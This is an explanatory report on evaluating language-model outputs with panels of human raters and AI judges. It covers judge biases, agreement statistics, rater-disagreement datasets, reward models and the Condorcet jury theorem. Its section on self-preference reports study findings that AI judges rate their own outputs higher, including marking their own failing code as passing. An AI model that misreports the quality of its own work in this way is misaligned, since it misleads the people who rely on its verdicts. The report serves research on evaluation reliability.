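# Using several human and AI evaluators to judge model outputs, and combining their verdicts

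## How model outputs are judged, and what a single judge gets wrong

Most requests to a language model have many acceptable answers, so there is often no answer key, and an evaluator has to read the output and judge it. At first the evaluators were people, but since about 2023 other language models have taken over a large share of the work. Evaluators often disagree, and much of the research on evaluation is about how to handle this: how many evaluators to consult, which ones, and how to combine their verdicts into one result.

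In this report, an *item* is the single output, or pair of outputs to the same prompt, being judged. A *rater* is a human who judges items, and an *AI judge* is a language model prompted or trained to do the same. A *panel* is several raters or AI judges who judge the same items separately. An *aggregation rule*, such as majority vote or the mean, combines their verdicts into one.

### Formats, judges and uses

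The simplest format shows the judge one output and asks for a score, say from 1 to 5. Where a correct answer exists, the judge can check whether the output matches this reference answer. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. A newer format replaces the overall score with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as whether the answer avoids commas. HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants, has 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 test cases. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) examines the rubric format in detail.

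Two teams could use the same judge on the same answers and rank them differently because one asked for scores and the other for pairwise choices. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had thirteen models both score answers and compare them in pairs. When the answers came from six models of clearly different strength, a judge's scores matched its own pairwise choices between 46% and 78% of the time. When all six answers came from one capable model, no judge's scores and choices matched more than 42% of the time.

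The human raters may be crowd workers, experts in the subject, or ordinary users who vote on answers to their own questions. All of them are slow. Feng and colleagues timed graduate-level researchers, who took 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easier pairs and 10.4 on the harder ones. The same team estimates that 19,500 comparisons would require about $82,000 and 100 days with human experts, against less than $7 and an hour with a cheap AI judge. AI judges have probably spread more because of this price gap than because of any finding about their quality.

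*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the common use of AI judges to the MT-Bench study of 2023. The judges have improved much since then. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct verdicts, GPT-4o (released in May 2024) matched 66.7% of the labels and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) matched 96.4%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) says the early work already reported biases of position, length and self-preference, along with high agreement with humans. Those biases have not all faded at the same rate.

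Verdicts also have more uses than they once did. People still use them to compare models, on leaderboards and inside companies, but now also to train reward models, which learn to predict verdicts and then score a language model's outputs during its training. Some systems generate several answers and show the user the one an AI judge rates highest, and operators use AI judges to monitor deployed products. An occasional error does little harm on a leaderboard, which averages over thousands of items, but a model trained on a judge's verdicts will learn to produce more of whatever that judge overrates.

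### Random error and bias

Suppose a judge's score for an output is the output's true quality, plus a fixed bias *b*, plus noise that varies from one rating to the next with standard deviation σ. Average K independent ratings that share this bias and the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/K.

Averaging K ratings from the same judge reduces the noise but not the bias. If the noise is one point and the bias is half a point, the typical error, √(bias² + noise²/K), is 1.12 points for one rating, 0.71 for four and 0.51 for a hundred, and it never falls below the half-point bias.

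A judge's bias can distort the ranking of models when it depends on a feature that differs between outputs, such as their length or author. A harsh judge who takes a point off every output leaves the ranking unchanged.

Human raters make both random and systematic errors. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommender systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they met the same item again after a short interval. Ratings near the middle of the scale were the least consistent. Those users were not rating model outputs, so the figure is only a rough guide. This kind of error is random, and averaging repeated ratings reduces it. The paper also warns that people tend to mistake fluent text for true text, and that the first output a rater sees can affect their ratings for the rest of the session. Raters who share a bias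 like these can agree with one another and still be wrong.

An AI judge can be almost free of noise and still badly biased. Norman and colleagues reran each of sixteen judges several times on identical items. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a nearly perfect test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench. It also had the worst position bias of all the models in the study, which asking it again would not correct.

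*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that collecting more comparisons from a single judge does not make it possible to subtract its bias towards elaborate answers afterwards. The paper uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the difference between their scores. If the judge gives elaborate answers a bonus, the fitted scores converge on quality plus bonus, and an elaborate answer ranks above a better plain one whenever the bonus exceeds the difference in quality. Raising the assumed quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and lowering the assumed bonus by the same amount leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, so one cannot tell from the verdicts how much of a score is quality. The team checked this on 48 pools of real verdicts and found that a 26-fold increase in comparisons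 added no information about how much of a score was quality and how much was bonus.

An evaluator can measure a judge's length bias by writing the same content once tersely and once at length. Because the content is the same, any preference the judge shows between the two versions is bias. The evaluator can also use a small set of trusted labels to check whether a correction does more good than harm. Position bias is easier to deal with, because the evaluator can show the judge the same pair in both orders.

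### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias means favouring an answer because of its place in the prompt. Norman and colleagues tested 21 AI judges and found that the win rate of the first position differed from a neutral judge's 0.5 by between 0.002 and 0.192. Length bias means preferring the longer answer whatever its content. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time. Self-preference means favouring one's own outputs. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* that eight recent models ranked their own medical answers on average 1.22 places higher, in a list of eight, than the other judges did.

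A model's position bias can vary with the prompt and the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, it strongly favoured the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks fairly neutral in the tests of Norman and colleagues, at 0.041, yet in *BayesJudge* it chose the same position after the order was swapped on 795 pairs, and on 794 of those it chose the second. In the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second position in 64% of such cases. A team that relies on a published figure for its own setup is therefore taking a risk.

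The evidence on length conflicts more sharply. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict and found a correlation below 0.011 for every judge, including GPT-4o-mini, with the models' reasoning switched off. They conclude that length bias has become a small problem. But they used naturally occurring pairs, where the longer answer may be better, worse or just different, so a weak correlation is compatible with a strong preference for length when content is equal. Experiments that hold content fixed deserve more weight here. Xu and colleagues ran one on fifteen judges and found a marked preference for elaboration in five cheap judges and little in the most capable, though they tested two of the most capable on only one set of answers each. Obvious padding lost points, so the judges reward elaboration that looks substantial. *Judging the Judges*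 (2026) also found that three judges preferred answers that had been expanded without being improved, while a Claude model slightly preferred the unexpanded versions.

Two reward models seem to have opposite length biases. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI picked the correct solution to a school mathematics problem 81% of the time when that solution was the concise one, but 56% of the time when it was the verbose one. For DeBERTa, an older model, the rates were about 50% and 84%. Ansari and colleagues report that medical answers ranked 1.31 places better for each doubling in length, but they did not control for quality, and longer answers may well be more complete.

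Self-preference is hard to measure because a good model has good reason to rank its own answers highly. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other judges also ranked it first. The team therefore compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with the average rank it received from the other seven models. All eight models favoured themselves by this measure, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The measure cannot show who was right, because the other seven judges are also AI models and the physicians' review is incomplete.

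Pombal and colleagues avoided that difficulty by using criteria that a program can check. On a set of coding problems, eight of twelve judges were significantly more likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was their own than when it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, though it was right on 97% of all the tests and rarely made this error on an unrelated model's code. The effect was much weaker on a set of simple writing instructions, where it was significant for only two judges. The effect was most severe in pairwise comparison, and using a panel of judges reduced it but did not remove it.

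A model may favor its own outputs because of their label or because of their style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the selections were unlabeled. When the team added labels, judges gave higher scores to selections labeled with their own name, even if another model had made them. Ansari and colleagues, however, used true labels on ordinary answers and found that naming the models slightly weakened self-preference. Together, the two results suggest that judges in the usual blind evaluation favor familiar style, which hiding the names does not prevent.

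Researchers have documented other biases in AI judges, some of which human raters share. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which AI judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. *Play Favorites* (2025) lists others, including gender bias, deference to authority and failure to notice misinformation.

### Measuring agreement

The obvious way to compare two judges is percent agreement, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two people who pay no attention to the items will still agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

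κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect if each judge kept their overall habits but answered without regard to the item. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level.

Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers and agree on 70, and each picks answer A 60% of the time. By chance alone, both would pick A on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the pairs and both would pick B on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375. Although the raters agree on 70% of the pairs, their agreement is only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

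The correction for chance agreement grows when verdicts are lopsided. If each rater picked A 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.82, and two raters who agreed on 82 pairs in 100 would have a kappa of zero. Norman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.309 for GPT-4o's 66.7% on JudgeBench. For more than two raters, or for verdicts on a graded scale, the usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which also measures agreement beyond chance.

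Neither measure shows whether a judge's verdicts are correct, and a judge that scores high on one kind of item may not score high on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, but came second from last on JudgeBench.

### What the gold label discards

To score a judge, a benchmark needs one verdict per item that counts as correct. This verdict, called the *gold label*, is usually the majority vote of the item's human raters.

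Suppose ten raters compare a pair of answers, A and B, for each of two benchmark items. On the first item, six choose A and four choose B. On the second, all ten choose A. A majority vote labels both items A and discards the *label distribution*, the share of raters behind each verdict, which is 60 to 40 on the first item and 100 to 0 on the second. With only the majority label, the benchmark's users can't find out whether the four dissenters made a mistake or wanted something else from the answer.

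Using the majority vote as the gold label distorts scores. Suppose ten raters split six to four on one item and all agree on another. A rater picked at random will match the gold label 60% of the time on the first item and always on the second. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds, the average rater scores 80%. An AI judge that scores 95% there is good at predicting the majority, which may or may not be what its user wanted. A reward model trained on the same labels gets an equally certain target for both items.

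The close label could also easily change with a different set of raters. If 60% of all potential raters prefer A, a new random sample of ten will favor B about one time in six and tie about one time in five.

Close votes are common enough to matter. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates between human raters of 66% on one well-known data set and 63% on MT-Bench. In their own test, twenty graduate students judged pairs of answers, with different students seeing the two orders of each pair. The two verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent AI judge in the study, gave conflicting verdicts on 7% and 25%. The comparison is unfair to the students because their figures include differences of opinion between people as well as the effect of order, while a single model judged both orders.

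## Why human raters disagree: datasets with several ratings per item

Most published datasets contain only majority labels, but a few research teams have released every individual verdict, sometimes a hundred per item. Researchers can use these verdicts to see what people disagree about and check how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness.

### The data, the task and the rater

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works on rater disagreement and trace it to three sources. Some comes from the data, when a text is ambiguous, garbled or missing its context. Some comes from the task, such as vague instructions or a rating scale with more steps than people can use consistently. The rest comes from the raters, who differ in values and background, get tired, or click without reading. These sources interact, since the same text can be clear under one question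 and ambiguous under another. For example, raters who all find a joke rude may still disagree about whether it is "harmful".

The survey also separates systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation, which it could not. Suppose rater *j* scores item *i* on occasion *t*. One can write the score as

y_ijt = q_i + d_ij + e_ijt,

where q_i is the average opinion of everyone who might have rated the item, d_ij is the gap between that average and rater *j*'s settled opinion, and e_ijt is whatever happened on the day, such as a slip. The settled differences d are systematic and the slips e are random. In the usual design each rater sees each item once, so the data contain only the sum of the two. To separate them, somebody has to ask the same rater again, because d stays the same on the second occasion and e does not.

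*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the name "human label variation" for disagreement that is genuine, is subjective, or arises because several answers are plausible, and argues that datasets should keep a record of it.

Predicting which items people will disagree about is hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six features of a text, and only length was significantly associated with disagreement among human coders, who disagreed more about longer texts. According to Xu and Jurgens, raters' political and racial attitudes are associated with different judgments of toxicity, but demographic attributes do not consistently explain differences on less charged tasks such as judging word similarity.

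### Diverging preferences between chatbot answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs, marking a slight preference, a significant preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 in about 12,000 pairs. Zhang and Wang's team took the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference. Most of the prompts came from real users.

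The team counted a pair as diverging when raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. Preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Both formats allowed ties, so forced choices cannot explain the disagreement. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. HelpSteer2 raters disagreed less often, but a larger share of their disagreements involved significant preferences on both sides.

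Weighted Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between raters, was low on both datasets, at 0.268 on MultiPref and 0.389 on HelpSteer2. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so two raters with strong and opposite preferences lower it far more than two who differ by one step. The difference between the two values is harder to interpret, because the rating formats differ and, as James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, label imbalance and missing ratings affect agreement measures.

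To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. The table gives the share of diverging pairs to which each cause applied. A pair could have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
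| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
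| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it was a matter of personal preference. A HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, and the user might have wanted either of the two answers. In one, the model introduced itself in prose as a robust and scalable server, while the other showed only a command prompt.

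The frequencies depend heavily on the prompts. Safety concerns and competing refusals are common in MultiPref and absent from HelpSteer2, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness. A company whose users mostly ask for help with spreadsheets should expect different frequencies.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference, since factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt play a part in over 75% of cases. The evidence is weaker than that sounds, because when three of the authors labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset to check the list of causes, they agreed only moderately on which causes applied (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Also, nobody asked the raters themselves, who may have had reasons that a reader of the pair would not guess.

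Some evidence on why raters disagree comes from natural language inference, a task in which a rater reads a short text and decides whether a statement about it is definitely true, definitely false or neither. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories from a linguist's point of view. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), raters explained their own labels, and the causes based on their explanations matched the linguists' causes with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.30.

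### Reward models and AI judges on split pairs

Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the model's scores for A and B. If six of ten raters prefer A and the developer trains on the majority label, training keeps pushing the scores apart. If the developer trains on all ten votes, the best fit is a 60% chance that a rater prefers A, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

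Training on every vote may still not distinguish a mild consensus from a bitter split if each answer gets only one score. The same gap of 0.41 can arise when raters are sharply divided or when they all find A very slightly better but vote a little erratically.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored the two answers in a pair nearly as far apart when raters were split as when they agreed. They trained a model on HelpSteer2's combined labels to predict scores from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 when their preferences diverged, and 1.34 when there were significant preferences on both sides. Training on all the individual ratings made the gaps smaller but did not make the split pairs recognisable.

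The team then tried to identify the seriously split pairs by looking for small gaps in score. It measured success by AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen split pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing would give 0.5, and all the single-score models did slightly worse, with results between 0.40 and 0.49.

The proposed remedy is to have the reward model predict a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. A wide spread marks an answer that some people like and others do not. The team flags a pair as divisive when

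|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

is small, with λ tuned on separate data. This raised the AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and the model was as good as the standard ones at predicting which answer people preferred. Another version, which predicts the share of raters who would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2 and was slightly less accurate about preferences. So disagreement is partly predictable from the text, but a filter this weak would miss many split pairs and flag many agreed ones.

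AI judges often named a winner even when human raters disagreed. An AI judge using the instructions from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat prompts, named a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs where raters agreed on one and in 73.8% of the pairs where they disagreed. On HelpSteer2, the rates were 64.6% when raters agreed and 57.3% when they disagreed.

The judge also consistently preferred certain kinds of answer on pairs where human raters disagreed. When one answer complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, it chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, it usually chose refusals that referred the user to a professional and rejected those that only said the model couldn't help. On underspecified prompts, it gave answers that covered several interpretations an average score of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that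 asked the user what they meant.

WildBench, a benchmark built on real conversations, showed the same tendency. The team used its reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time. In six others, a model asked for clarification, and its answer lost in five. The samples are small, the answers came from 2024 models, and newer judges may behave differently.

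Whether the judge is unfair depends on what the benchmark is for. If most users want an answer, a judge that marks down refusals correctly predicts their preferences. But if a developer has decided that its model should refuse any request that some people consider unsafe, the benchmark counts that policy as a lack of ability. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would make the benchmarks a cleaner test of ability, but would also drop prompts on which users would notice real differences between models.

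### Safety ratings from different groups of people

Disagreement about safety is probably a bigger problem for developers than disagreement about headings, because safety labels help determine what a model will say. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) had 96 raters in India and the United States judge 990 conversations between people and a chatbot. Each conversation received 40 ratings on each of 24 safety questions. On about a quarter of the conversations, raters split almost evenly, with 15 to 25 on each side. A panel of the usual three to five raters could easily miss such a split.

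The team also compared raters' complete sets of answers about a conversation, coding each set as 72 zeros and ones and measuring how far two raters' codes differed. The average distance was 0.030 between two American raters and 0.064 between two Indian raters. If these are shares of the 72 entries, the American pairs differed on about one question out of 24 and the Indian pairs on slightly more than two. Women agreed with one another more than men did, with an average distance of 0.037 compared with 0.060, and their ratings differed significantly from men's.

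The differences attributed here to nationality and gender may have a narrower cause. American men and women had almost the same internal distance, 0.031 and 0.029, so the gap between the sexes comes mainly from India. Among Indian raters, men from one of the two recruitment platforms had an unusually large distance of 0.123. That platform supplied only twelve Indian raters, men and women combined, so a handful of men could account for much of the pattern. A large distance within a group could also reflect either varied opinions or hasty work.

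*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents two larger collections. One of them, DICES-990, has 173 raters and the same number of conversations as the earlier study. That study ran two rounds with 96 raters each, and 19 people took part in both, so it also had 173 raters (96 + 96 − 19). DICES-990 therefore appears to pool the ratings from those two rounds and should not count as independent confirmation of the earlier findings.

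In DICES-350, by contrast, all the raters lived in the United States, and the team aimed to balance age and ethnic groups when recruiting them. Each rater judged all 350 conversations, so differences between groups cannot arise because one group saw harder items. The team removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

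Which group agrees most in these data depends on how agreement is measured. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did, as measured by a reliability coefficient. But White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer, and multiracial raters were the least likely.

The raters' majority verdict also contradicted the label from the company's trust and safety experts in 34% of the conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the experts judged the conversation unsafe and the majority of raters judged it safe. In the other 4%, it was the reverse.

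Careless raters could distort these verdicts in either direction. A conversation counted as unsafe for a rater who answered yes to any of 16 safety questions. A rater who wrongly clicks yes on 1% of questions would therefore mark about 15% of harmless conversations as unsafe, since 1 − 0.99^16 is 0.149. A rater who skims and clicks no to every question will mark every conversation as safe. The team removed people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but it acknowledges that more work is needed to tell sincere disagreement from error.

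### How much of it is carelessness

*Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023) notes that raters still disagree after dataset builders tighten quality control. It describes how builders tend to blame an outlying label on an inattentive rater. Crowd workers do have an incentive to hurry, so someone who trusts majority labels could argue that inattention explains most apparent differences of opinion.

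The error figures in the table, 14% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2, count errors in the chatbot's answers, not careless ratings. One rater may have carelessly missed a false statement, while another saw it and did not much mind. Missed errors therefore explain at most about a quarter of the diverging pairs. But inattention could also have caused some of the splits that the team attributed to style, since a rater who chooses at random between a long answer and a short one can appear to disagree with others about length.

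A better test is to screen raters strictly and see whether they still disagree. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) did this in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* for ChaosNLI, a dataset of 4,645 items with 100 labels each. Two of its three parts contain inference items on which only three of the five original raters had chosen the majority label. In the third, raters choose the more likely explanation of a short story's ending. Workers on the inference items first had to get five easy ones right, and about 40% failed. The team then mixed more easy items into the work and blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%. The remaining workers got about 92% of them right.

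Some disagreements nearly disappeared when a hundred new raters judged each item. One item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones and asks whether she is listening to music. Three of the original five raters had said definitely yes, but 93 of the new hundred said that one cannot tell. That is about the level of agreement expected if all raters share the same view and answer wrongly by mistake 8% of the time. Another item describes a person gliding with a huge parachute and asks whether the person is falling to safety. The hundred raters split 50 to 50, which mistakes at that rate could not explain. Overall, the new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the items in one inference part and 32% in the other.

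Nie and colleagues then had 100 new raters label 200 items from each part. On a scale where 0 means identical label distributions and 1 means no overlap, the two groups differed by 0.04 to 0.07. The best language models of the time differed from the human distribution by at least 0.21. The majority label was less stable. The two groups' majority labels matched on 97% and 94% of items in two of the parts, but on only 86% in the third, even with 100 people in each group.

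This agrees with earlier work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019). In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, they drew on five well-known inference datasets and found that disagreement often persisted as they collected more ratings and varied the amount of context. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) notes that the high overall agreement reported for those datasets concealed particular items on which people were divided.

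A reproducible split does not prove that the raters hold different opinions. If every rater tossed a coin over the parachute item, two groups of a hundred would both split about 50-50. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters could tick more than one label but ticked only one in 83% of responses. This suggests that most people had a clear opinion when they answered, though they might have had a different one a month later.

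Only a second round of ratings from the same people can settle that. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consistency is Key* that researchers should routinely measure whether raters agree with themselves. Xu and Jurgens report the team's finding that people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two people who shared a settled opinion but were each that inconsistent would also disagree with each other about 25% of the time. On an evenly split item, two random raters disagree half the time, so noise of that size would account for about half of the disagreement.

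The same arithmetic can be applied to preferences between chatbot answers. In the two datasets that Feng and colleagues cite, human raters disagree a little over a third of the time. If they contradicted themselves a quarter of the time, noise would explain most of that disagreement. The 25% comes from other tasks, so this is only a reason not to assume that noise is small. Raters may also contradict themselves without being careless, because they notice a different reading of an ambiguous text the second time.

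The safety study by Aroyo and colleagues included such a second pass. Of the 19 raters who took part in both rounds, four months apart, 11 contradicted themselves at least ten times and one did so 3,199 times. The team finds this concerning. Ten contradictions may be very few, though, because the average rater judged about 410 conversations per round and answered 25 questions on each. The rate depends heavily on how many of those conversations the rater saw in both rounds. The count of 3,199 is serious on any assumption, since it would be 13% of the answers even if that rater had judged all 990 conversations twice.

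Checking whether raters are consistent with themselves is fairer than removing those who disagree with the majority, because a rater with unusual but steady opinions can pass. ARTICLE, a method by Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, uses a language model to estimate a rater's quality from the consistency of their own labels.

Carelessness and other noise therefore cause much of the disagreement in these datasets, and possibly most of it in some. They do not explain the sharpest splits among screened raters, which majority voting handles poorly.

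### What better instructions can change

Written guidelines can reduce disagreement when raters are unsure what the categories mean. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, sorted about 21,500 outputs of Meta's Llama models into six categories, such as answer, partial answer, refusal and harmful refusal. Two people labelled each output and a third resolved disagreements. The team wrote its guidelines partway through the labelling. For one model, Llama 2-Chat 7B, the share of outputs on which the two annotators disagreed then fell from about 8% to about 3%.

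The guidelines may not account for all of the rise in agreement from 92% to 97%. The annotators were the paper's authors and some helpers, they discussed hard cases, and they had more practice by the time the guidelines were introduced. The task was also easy from the start. About three quarters of that model's outputs were plain answers, so annotators would agree about 58% of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement (kappa) rose from roughly 0.81 to 0.93, compared with 0.268 for the raters of chatbot answers in MultiPref.

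Most of the recorded disagreements were about the boundaries between categories. In 93 cases the annotators disagreed about whether an output was a partial answer or a failure to answer, and in 66 about whether it was an answer or a partial one. One output congratulated William on his marriage to "[insert name here]". Nobody has strong views on whether this counts as an answer, so a rule can settle it without losing useful information.

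A different kind of disagreement arose when a model explained that a man called Tanaka had never been to Lebanon because he was too busy working as a ninja. An annotator with an East Asian background marked this as harmful, and a North African annotator saw nothing wrong with it. If the team added a rule about ninjas, both annotators would give the same label. But one would be recording an opinion they do not hold, and users of the dataset would have no way of knowing.

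The causes of disagreement in the preference data can be divided in a similar way. If raters miss factual errors, telling them to check claims and giving them time to do so should remove some disagreement and make the labels more accurate. If a prompt is unclear, telling raters what the user wanted will help, but if nobody knows what that was, the instruction merely picks one reading. A rule that the shorter of two correct answers wins would make raters agree about length, but the labels would then reflect the rule writer's taste. The same applies to format, style in creative writing and much of the disagreement about refusals.

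Some disagreement comes from missing context. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examined why people differ over how two pieces of text relate to each other, for example as cause and effect. It attributes 31% of the differences to inherent ambiguity. Others arose because workers saw only one or two sentences on either side of the text and had to imagine the rest of the story. Showing them more of the novel would presumably reduce those differences but do little about the ones caused by ambiguity.

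A developer may want to suppress disagreement if it needs to know whether outputs comply with its safety policy, since the raters' private opinions don't matter for that purpose. But in the DICES comparison, the experts, who write the rater guidelines, differed from the crowd's majority on a third of the conversations and were nearly always stricter. Labels that follow the experts could therefore be right for enforcing the policy and still poorly reflect what users consider unsafe.

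Giving raters the same guidelines also doesn't ensure that they agree. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), small teams drawn from five annotators looked for arguments with an unstated part. The task and guidelines were the same for every team, but Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches. The researchers attribute this mainly to who was on each team, because differences between the topics did not explain it. If they had used only the pair that agreed most, they would have reported a reliable dataset and might never have noticed how much agreement varied between teams.

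## The theory of combining votes when there is a right answer

Some items have a right answer, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Judges who disagree about such an item cannot all be right. A panel is worth using if its combined verdict is right more often than a single judge's. Whether it is depends on how accurate the judges are and whether they make mistakes on the same items.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

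The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. It also assumes that the voters' errors are independent, so one voter getting an item wrong doesn't change the probability that another does. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority of an odd number of voters is right increases with the number of voters and approaches 1.

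For n voters, that chance is the sum of the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, h) p^h (1 − p)^(n−h), for h from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h voters out of n. Take three voters who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Nine such voters reach 90.1%, and twenty-five reach 98%. As the panel grows, the share of correct votes settles near 70%, and the majority only needs that share to exceed half.

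By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter when each voter is usually wrong. If nine independent voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 27% of the time.

Under Condorcet's assumptions, no rule does better than majority vote if the two options are equally likely to be correct beforehand. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves this by showing that, when voters are equally accurate, the option with more votes is always more likely to be correct.

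### Voters who share their mistakes

Panel members who never see one another's verdicts can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against treating secret voting as a guarantee of independence, because voters usually share evidence, concepts and working conditions. A misleading witness report pushes every juror who hears it towards the same error.

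Suppose nine voters are each right 70% of the time, but on half the items all nine share a single verdict. On those items, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one voter. On the other half, they vote independently and the majority is right 90.1% of the time. Overall, the majority is right on 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 90.1%, or about 80% of the items, which is little better than three independent voters. Adding more voters who copy in this way could raise the accuracy to at most 85%.

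Voters can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. Suppose 30% of the answers in a test contain a convincing false claim, and each judge is right on 21% of those answers and 91% of the others, which again averages 70%. Suppose also that the judges' errors are *conditionally independent*, meaning that within each of these two groups of answers, one judge's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. Across the whole test, their errors are still correlated, because a mistake by one judge makes it more likely that the answer contains a false claim, and therefore that the other judges are wrong too.

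In this case, nine judges barely improve on one. Their majority verdict is right on almost all ordinary answers and 2% of the misleading ones, or about 71% of all answers. Three judges would do slightly better, at 72%, and a very large panel would fall back to 70%, because it would get every ordinary answer right and every misleading one wrong.

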